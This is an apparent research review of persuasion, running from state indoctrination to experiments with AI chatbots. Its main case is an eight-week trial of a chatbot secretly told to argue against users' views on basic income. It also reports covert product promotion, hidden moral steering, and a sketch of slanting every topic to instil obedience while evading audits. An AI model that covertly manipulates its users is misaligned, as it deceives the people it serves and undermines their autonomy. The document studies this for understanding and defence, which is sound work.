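Both sets of findings can be right if people react against threats, compulsion or hostility towards their group, but not against argument. Survey participants read a few paragraphs on a subject such as gun control from a stranger who has no power over them, and they can disagree without consequences. But German families in Ohio faced a law against their language, and Croatian villagers heard songs celebrating men who had fought against them.

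The best support comes from comparisons within a single study, because the two kinds of research differ in many other ways. In Croatia, the more hostile station had the larger effect. In Huang's experiment, the poem and the editorial lowered opinions of the government, while the blandest message, about the television show, did not clearly do so. Both comparisons are small, and the messages differed in more than their hostility. The American and Catalan studies cannot separate the effect of compulsion from that of the message it carried. They also measured identity and behaviour years later, whereas the survey experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes. Researchers may also be more likely to write up a striking backlash than a policy that had no effect.

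Compulsion often works, as it did when East Germany pushed families to replace confirmation with a secular ceremony. Fouka suggests that schooling is more likely to build a national identity when the goal is attainable, the rewards for joining the majority are high and enforcement is strict. The ban on German did not stop families from using it at home or in Sunday schools, and they faced little penalty for refusing to become more American, whereas an East German child who refused the ceremony could be denied a university place. A threat may therefore provoke a backlash mainly when people have both a strong identity of their own and a safe way to pass it on.

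The survey experiments are also a poor guide to how people would react to an attempt to change their values. Most tested facts and policies that participants could reconsider without giving up anything they lived by. A polite chatbot's message urging devout parents to raise their children without religion might still feel much more like the ban on German, and more so if the parents discovered that the chatbot had been steering them.

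## Persuasive conversations with AI

With chatbots, researchers can randomize tens of thousands of persuasive conversations, far more than any team of canvassers could hold. In most of these experiments, adults rate their opinion before and after talking with an AI that openly argues for a position. The single conversation about basic income in the study by Velez and colleagues followed this design.

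Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, then talked with a model instructed to persuade them. They had to stay for only two rounds of messages, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. Across all the versions, agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. These points measure distance along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

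Reading a 200-word argument by one of the same models moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them 3 to 4 points more.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Developers can adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training, a stage called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This system is a simple AI optimizer, but it chose replies only for their predicted effect on what people would say at the end of the conversation, not on what they would think a year later.

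Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3 among openly available models, and it made a small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. The developers' own post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, while a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The researchers attribute gains of up to 51% to post-training.

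A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to use the doorstep canvassers' method worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive, although that method had worked better than argument alone in Kalla and Broockman's experiment on immigration. This may be partly because a chatbot has no life story to tell.

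Personalizing the conversations increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and never by more than 1. The researchers gave some models participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well. Participants tend to explain their views during a conversation anyway, which may leave little for a personal profile to add. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a generic one. Their AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message, so that advantage probably depends on the model and its instructions.

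The best predictor of a chatbot's success in the UK experiments was the number of checkable factual claims it made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences between versions. Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized information. The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots persuasive, because telling a model to invent facts did not increase its effect. It is more likely that accuracy fell because a model trying to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones.

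The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective models, instructions and training could shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Results from newer models complicate the finding about facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, using the same instruction to provide information. GPT-5 won over about 11% of people with the instruction and about 20% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do slightly better with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Changes were no larger in conversations with more sources and numbers, but they were larger in those that urged people to act, such as by calling a representative. People's agreement may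 have prompted the urging, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems to agree.

### Voters in three countries

Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies, because most voters already know which party they support. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

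The table compares people who talked with a candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's. It shows the difference in the share who said they would vote for that candidate.

| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
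| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Because the two groups heard opposite arguments, these differences are larger than the effect of one chatbot alone. Among people who talked with the Harris chatbot, for instance, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points during the conversation.

The researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots moved opinion on the measure by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 or 3 for the presidential candidates. Kalla and Broockman had found the same contrast among human campaigners.

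In Canada, telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence reduced the rise in Poilievre's support from 7.2 to 2.5 points. The same instruction made no clear difference to Carney's support or to voting intentions in Poland, so the results only partly support the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through facts. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate.

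Even the American effect looks large compared with the estimate that ordinary campaign contact persuades one voter in 800. But these participants had agreed to pay attention for several minutes, and they answered immediately afterward.

### Chatbots against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders and AI the same task. Their four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three covered ten UK policies. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

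| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the average AI conversation. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

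For the coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement of 1 point could be due to chance.

The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This suggests that AI wins mainly by supplying more material than a person can type, not through any special understanding of how to change minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

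The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years, but canvassers do not usually work by typing to strangers. They might do better in person, where they can smile, pause and show that they care. But AI can also talk aloud, and in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) voice conversations shifted people's opinions even when the AI had no instructions to persuade.

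Chen and colleagues compared AI conversations with campaign advertisements. A video of under a minute raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition charged to state residents by 13.5 percentage points, while AI conversations raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, AI moved 13.6% of people and an advertisement about 6%, although the researchers took the advertisement figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The older model in that study had only matched the advertisements. Part of the newer models' lead over advertisements may come from holding people's attention for longer than a short video does.

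### Weakening a belief and strengthening one

The first widely noticed result on AI persuasion came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their reasons for believing it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The study originally reported results for 2,190 believers, but its corrected data record contains 2,094.

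Two years later, in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of this effect one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The AI still persuaded participants when they knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when a single message answering their own reasons replaced the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was instructed to argue without facts or reasoning.

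Halving the length of the replies did not matter either. This seems to conflict with the result on slowed-down AI, but those replies were less than a fifth of their normal length. A few good counterarguments may also be enough to change someone's mind about one particular theory, while a broad policy has many aspects on which someone might be persuaded.

How people see an AI sometimes affects how well it persuades them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that an AI was equally effective when researchers presented it as a human expert. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI was less persuasive about common economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. An actor that used a popular chatbot to promote its own values might lose much of the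 effect once the public knew it was doing so.

Reducing belief in a conspiracy theory is also different from giving someone a new conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to either strengthen or weaken 1,968 people's confidence in their existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 made people less confident, for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it made them more confident. People who already hold a firm view have little room to become firmer, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that it may be easier for a chatbot to weaken people's attachment to one value than to commit them to another. AI can do more than correct errors, though, since other experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues have used it to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

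### What is left after months

Most of the effect on political attitudes fades. The table shows how much remained when researchers contacted participants again.

| Conversation | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on US presidential candidates | Over a month | 26%, not clearly different from zero |
| AI on UK policies, against expert humans | 5–10 months | 14% |
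| Human persuaders on the same policies | 5–10 months | 5%, not clearly different from zero |
| AI or canvassers on charitable giving | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the longest follow-up. Among the 2,782 people who answered again about the policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because few people would remember the wanted answer after most of a year. The decay also seems to slow down. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% remained at the follow-up. This comparison is rough, because the 40% is a one-month figure from different people and an older model.

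The American election result depends considerably on the method. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained after a month. They checked whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. But this method also counts people who changed their minds for another reason and stayed changed. Comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned avoids this problem and gives the less certain 26% in the table. Lin and colleagues correctly argue that their method is better at detecting small effects. They also argue that other causes are unlikely within an eight-minute conversation.

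The same choice matters in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). People who had talked with an AI about conspiracy theories surrounding the assassination of Charlie Kirk were far less inclined to believe them immediately afterwards. But when another event prompted new conspiracy theories, the planned comparison between the original groups showed no clear difference in belief, with an estimate close to zero and a range of about 3 points either way. The conversation changed what people thought about one event without making them generally more sceptical.

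Retention can also fall because the comparison group changes, as it did in Taiwan. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI corrected a common misconception. By the two-month follow-up, belief in the misconception had risen again by 6 points among the people the AI had corrected, but it had also fallen by nearly 10 points among people whose AI had never mentioned the correction. Most of the apparent fading therefore came from the change in the comparison group.

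### Values, children and rival persuaders

Very few experiments have tried to change anything like a value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgement. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later.

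These results are less impressive than they look. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations would not reveal this drift, because the acts they covered started with an average rating near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled it out, but choosing the direction at random for every act would have been more convincing. Participants were also judging particular acts, and their views on how severely to punish the same people did not change consistently.

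*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examined something closer to a general standard for judging actions. Some participants talked with a chatbot that judged actions by moral rules, and others with one that judged them by their consequences. Both groups moved towards their chatbot's way of judging. At a later follow-up, the shift towards rules had partly faded, while the shift towards consequences had not clearly changed. Each group had only about 60 people.

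*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports another experiment, with 400 people, in which conversations with an AI increased intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The effect was about 0.4 SD and had not shrunk after two weeks. Many people would like to be more open-minded, so the AI was probably encouraging something they already approved of, much as the television programme about freedom and equality did. Making them value something they did not already approve of, such as obedience, would be a different task.

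None of these studies followed people for as long as a year, and none included children, although schooling produced some of the longest-lasting changes in the historical record. Researchers have good reasons not to test persuasive AI on children, but experiments on adults cannot show what would happen to a child who asked a chatbot about right and wrong every day from the age of six.

Studies of repeated conversations are also rare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies tested a single occasion, often a single message. One exception is *Talk2AI* (2026), in which people discussed the same topic with the same AI over four weeks. This is closer to ordinary use, but four weeks is still a very short time to acquire a value.

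The other large gap is that each voter in the election experiments talked with a chatbot for only one candidate. A human opponent would struggle to answer 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, but another AI could do it easily. Researchers could test whether a rival chatbot cancels the effect by having each participant talk with both sides in random order, then asking for their opinion a month later. If the second chatbot can undo most of the first one's effect, the results of these experiments may depend more on whether people hear from anyone else than on how persuasive AI is.

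## An eight-week trial of covert persuasion by a chatbot

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' views would probably be more subtle. Velez and colleagues ran the closest test so far of how much a subtle attempt could change people's views while they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

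Experiments with arranged conversations could overestimate an everyday chatbot's influence because their participants had agreed to discuss politics, which few people do with a chatbot in ordinary life. They could also underestimate it because participants talked with an unfamiliar chatbot, usually only once. People have time to come to trust an assistant they use every day, and it can return to a subject for weeks.

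### The chatbot and its instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot, which used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search and a voice mode. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks the researchers paid these people to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that it would become familiar. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

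They then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because opinions about it should have been easy to influence. Elected officials seldom discuss it, so many people hold their opinions on it loosely. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also relates to jobs and money, which people already ask chatbots about. AI companies have a plausible interest in the subject. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by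 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to bring up basic income only if the user was already talking about something like work, taxes or poverty. It was then to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. A supporter of basic income who asked whether warehouse jobs would survive automation might get ordinary career advice, followed by a sentence expressing doubt that cash payments would help. A second AI model checked these additions, and before the user saw a reply, the platform deleted any closing paragraph that seemed forced.

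### Eight weeks against one conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% range 0 to 0.07), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (range 0.31 to 0.41). When the question about paying everyone $1,500 a month was yes-or-no, the covert arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

The covert effect could be zero. It is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction. The upper end of the range is more informative, because even 0.07 SD is only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect.

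The comparison does favour the overt conversation in one way, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last read a comment about basic income days or weeks before the survey. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among the 24% of respondents who'd had a conversation with a suitable opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who'd had one in the previous week. This pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a passing comment fades quickly, though people who talk to a chatbot about money the day before a survey may differ from other people.

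Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how much of each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, there is no measurement of how long the 0.36 SD effect lasted either.

### Few chances to raise the subject

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic. Without these additions, reaching that figure would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

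Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings. The table shows how often some of them came up on the platform.

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% |
| War in Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

People seem to use commercial chatbots in much the same way. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used a broader definition that included public policy and social issues, and found a share of 5.75% in late September. Requests for advice on how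 to vote made up about 0.01%.

Openings for persuasion become much more common at an election. The share of American Claude conversations about elections or voting rose from 0.51% in that September week to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judges and ballot measures. A company trying to influence a vote covertly would probably have its best chance there, because human campaigners found unfamiliar choices easiest to influence.

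The chatbot rarely brought up basic income in the trial, partly because it was cautious. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. A broad automatic count suggests that about 18 of those offered an opening to discuss basic income, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about two. Many of the other openings may have been too weak to use without arousing suspicion, but a bolder chatbot could have raised the subject more often.

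A chatbot can also create opportunities to persuade by suggesting what to talk about next. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that chatbots tried to steer the conversation and users followed in 18.3% of turns, while chatbots tried and failed in another 24.6%. It also found that successful steering was becoming more common. Most of these suggestions are presumably harmless follow-up questions, but a company could use similar ones to bring up a subject of its choice.

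### Little effect on those who heard the argument

Hearing the covert argument had an estimated effect of 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so scarce openings were not the only problem. The models were able to persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate test before the trial, a single overt conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

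A more likely reason is that the covert argument was short. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it raised the subject covertly, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. It also often hedged, especially when arguing against the policy, by acknowledging the benefits first.

More exposure did not seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would later provide. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The first group was no more persuaded than the second. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend either, though much of the exposure came in the last three weeks.

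This is weaker evidence against a cumulative effect than it sounds. The average person in the covert group had 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or a little under 0.03 SD per conversation. If every conversation added that much, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the trial was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The results make it very unlikely that each extra comment added nearly as much as an overt conversation, but they don't show whether the effects of hundreds of comments would add up.

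### A conversation about social media

In a shorter test during the familiarization period, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media, so the subject did come up. For half of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to direct web searches towards supporting evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

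The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, so about 60% of the effect remained. Later surveys found a smaller difference.

| Time after the first measurement | Effect (SD) | Share of initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.10 | 60% |
| 5–8 weeks | 0.06–0.08 | 35–50% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 | 16%, not clearly different from zero |

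The 60% is a rough figure. The three-week effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18 SD, so it may have almost disappeared or not faded at all. The researchers also had not preregistered this test. The most durable change was in a factual belief. Eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided version were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful.

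So persuasion can stay hidden and still have a moderate effect, as long as people spend a whole conversation on the subject. In this test, the researchers paid them to do so.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. All four differences were barely statistically significant. They were also much smaller than the reaction to the overt conversation, which people rated 1.55 SD higher than a neutral conversation for trying to persuade them.

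Neither trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages people sent fell measurably. But the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this on paying customers could lose some of them. That is plausible, though people who dislike a chatbot's comments may still stay if it is good at everything else. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

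### Reasons the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere

The trial's design made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, paid participants to use the chatbot often, and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a high-profile election.

Other features of the trial probably reduced the effect. The researchers changed only the chatbot's written instructions and did not train the model to persuade, although post-training had made other models considerably more persuasive. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust compared with the years some people will spend with one assistant. Every participant was an adult, so the trial cannot show how children would respond.

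The trial also measured attitudes to one policy, universal basic income. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which messages that linked basic income to social equality or family tradition shifted support across party lines. A chatbot that used such arguments could change people's view of the policy by appealing to values they already held, without changing those values.

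Comments like those in the trial would probably change a value even less, although a value is relevant to far more conversations than basic income is.

### Steering every topic at once

A chatbot designed to make people value obedience could try to influence them in almost any conversation about other people, even if they never mentioned politics. It could give slightly more credit to the person in charge when a user complained about a boss, asked how to handle a child who refused to do homework, or wanted help appealing a parking fine. This approach would largely avoid the shortage of opportunities that limited the trial.

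Some evidence suggests that slanted help can influence people without their noticing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, gave people biased suggestions while they wrote about social issues. Both their writing and their later survey answers moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people beforehand or afterwards did not help. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), both Democrats and Republicans who used a politically slanted chatbot moved towards its position.

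In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 41%, and only 15% of users reported noticing any bias. The chatbot therefore kept about half of its advantage over the search page even when it hid its aim.

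In all these experiments, though, people were working on a task directly related to the slant. Someone choosing between books they have never read may follow a small nudge without caring much about the outcome. A slight difference in tone across thousands of unrelated conversations might be even weaker than the 54 words in the trial, and no one has tested whether its effects would add up to a change in values.

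Velez and colleagues respond that broader steering would be easier to catch. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. A slant that affects many topics would show up in more of those answers. This method should work well against a sudden change like the one in the trial. It would work less well against a slant that appeared only after the chatbot had learned a user's views, or one present since the chatbot's release, because auditors would then have no earlier answers for comparison. Auditors would also have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like, which is easier for basic income than for how much respect an employee owes a boss.

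## How long changes last and what makes persuasion succeed

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Audience | Exposure | Rival messages | Coercion | Change | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi childhood | Children | Up to 12 years | Mostly excluded | Yes | 0.2–0.3 SD more antisemitic | Measured only 51–61 years later |
| Chinese politics textbooks | Teenagers | 3 years | Restricted | Compulsory exams | 0.1–0.25 SD | 1–3 years later, no sign of fading |
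| Taiwanese history textbooks | Young teenagers | About a year | Yes | Compulsory schooling | 18 points, or 0.5 SD | 1 point after 12–18 years, as others caught up |
| East German views of the state | All ages | 40 years | Some, from western television | Yes | 0.4 SD | Half left after 27 years |
| East German religion | Families | 40 years | Churches stayed open | Yes | People with no religion: under 8% to 69% | No recovery after 22 years |
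| Ban on German in US schools | Children | Up to 4 years | Family and church | Yes | Backlash of 7–9 points | About 20 years later |
| Rwandan hate radio | Mostly adults | Up to a year | Few | Yes | 10% of participants in the genocide | During the genocide |
| *New Dawn* in Rwanda | Adults | 1 year | Restricted | No | Perceived norms, few beliefs | End of the year |
| Berlusconi's channels | All ages | About 5 extra years | Yes | No | 1 point of the vote | Still there after 18 years |
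| Doorstep conversations on prejudice | Adults | 10 minutes | Yes | No | 0.04–0.08 SD in larger trials | Still there after 4 months |
| Overt AI conversations on UK policies | Adults | Minutes | Yes | No | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% left after 5–10 months |
| Covert chatbot comments | Adults | 8 weeks | Yes | No | 0.03 SD | End of the trial |

Most of the changes that lasted for decades came from years of exposure under a government that could punish people for resisting. The audience usually included children, and rivals were usually weak. Because these features tend to occur together, the table cannot show which of them mattered. It probably also leaves out many campaigns that had no effect, since researchers are more likely to look for a long-run effect where they expect one. A better way to test each supposed condition for success is to look for a case that doesn't fit it.

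### Cases that don't fit

Mass persuasion can have lasting effects on adults as well as children, although youth is the most common explanation for lasting change. Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that adult years under communism affected people's politics more than childhood years did, and Berlusconi's channels seem to have influenced people over 55 about as much as children under 10. In both cases the adults had lived with the influence every day for years. Perhaps a few years of lessons can change a child as much as a much longer exposure changes an adult. Attempts to persuade the young can also fail, as the ban on German showed.

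Nazi indoctrination clearly worked better where it agreed with existing beliefs. Voigtländer and Voth found that growing up under the regime had less effect on Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s in towns where Social Democrats and Communists had been strong. Their estimates imply that this generation's answers were about 0.35 points more hostile to Jews on the seven-point scale in towns where the left had its average share of the vote (17% by their measure). In the most left-wing towns the figure was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. *Hatred transformed* (Voth and Voigtländer 2012), a summary of this work, concludes that mass indoctrination can manipulate the young only if the new beliefs are not completely at odds with existing norms.

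East German atheism is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing beliefs limit persuasion, because it spread in a country where most parents had still been baptizing their children. But penalties caused much of that spread. Existing beliefs may therefore limit the effect of teaching more than the effect of threats, at least where the threats change what children learn at home.

The Allied occupation of Germany tests two other conditions, the exclusion of rival messages and the support of institutions. After 1945 the occupying powers ran or licensed all newspapers and other media, rewrote school curricula and put millions of people through denazification, a programme of questionnaires and tribunals meant to remove Nazis from public life. Antisemitism went from official policy to public taboo. Yet American surveys classed almost 40% of Germans as antisemitic in 1946, and later surveys put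 the figure at around a third into the 1970s. The surveys defined antisemitism in different ways, but they show no sign of a rapid change in attitudes.

The Americans ran the most intrusive denazification programme, which affected a quarter of the people in their zone. They made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about the Holocaust. German support for denazification in the zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949, partly because minor offenders were often punished quickly while more important Nazis escaped. The British concentrated on powerful Nazis, and Germans in their zone generally wanted them to go further. In 1996 and 2006, antisemitism was markedly lower in the former British zone than in the American one, even after Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for how people had voted before the war.

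They attribute the difference to resentment of the American programme, which would make it another case of backlash against compulsion. This is plausible, but there were only four zones, and Bavaria differed from northwest Germany in many other ways. The Soviet zone also had a tough programme, yet it ended up with little antisemitism, though forty years of communist rule followed.

Institutions may persuade better when people keep needing something from them. An East German family needed a university place, and a Klan member might want help with his business. By contrast, a German filling in an American questionnaire mostly wanted to finish it.

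Mass persuasion can succeed without shutting out rival messages. Most East Germans could watch West German television, yet they still came to expect more from the state than West Germans did. Rival messages matter most when people hold an opinion mainly because they recently heard one side, as many voters do late in a campaign.

Postwar Germany also fits poorly with the idea that changing perceived norms changes minds. Few public norms have changed as abruptly as Germany's norm on antisemitism did in 1945, but people who had grown up under the Nazis were still unusually hostile to Jews fifty years later. People may follow a public norm when they talk to strangers while their family and friends keep to a different one.

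So no single one of these conditions seems necessary for change to last. In most of the cases where it did last, something such as a family, a welfare system, an organization or a circle of friends kept renewing the change after the original messages stopped.

### How much adults change on their own

How much adults' views change in ordinary life helps show how hard they are to influence. The long-running US General Social Survey interviewed several groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to compare two accounts of why people's answers change. In one, people revise their views and keep the revision. In the other, each person has a settled opinion, and their answers vary around it because of that week's news or a misread question.

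A third interview can distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. The survey asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary departures from a settled view, the third answer would be as likely to match the first as the second, so about 129 people would repeat their new answer. If all were lasting, nearly all 257 would. The actual number was 147. The 18 people above the expected 129, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

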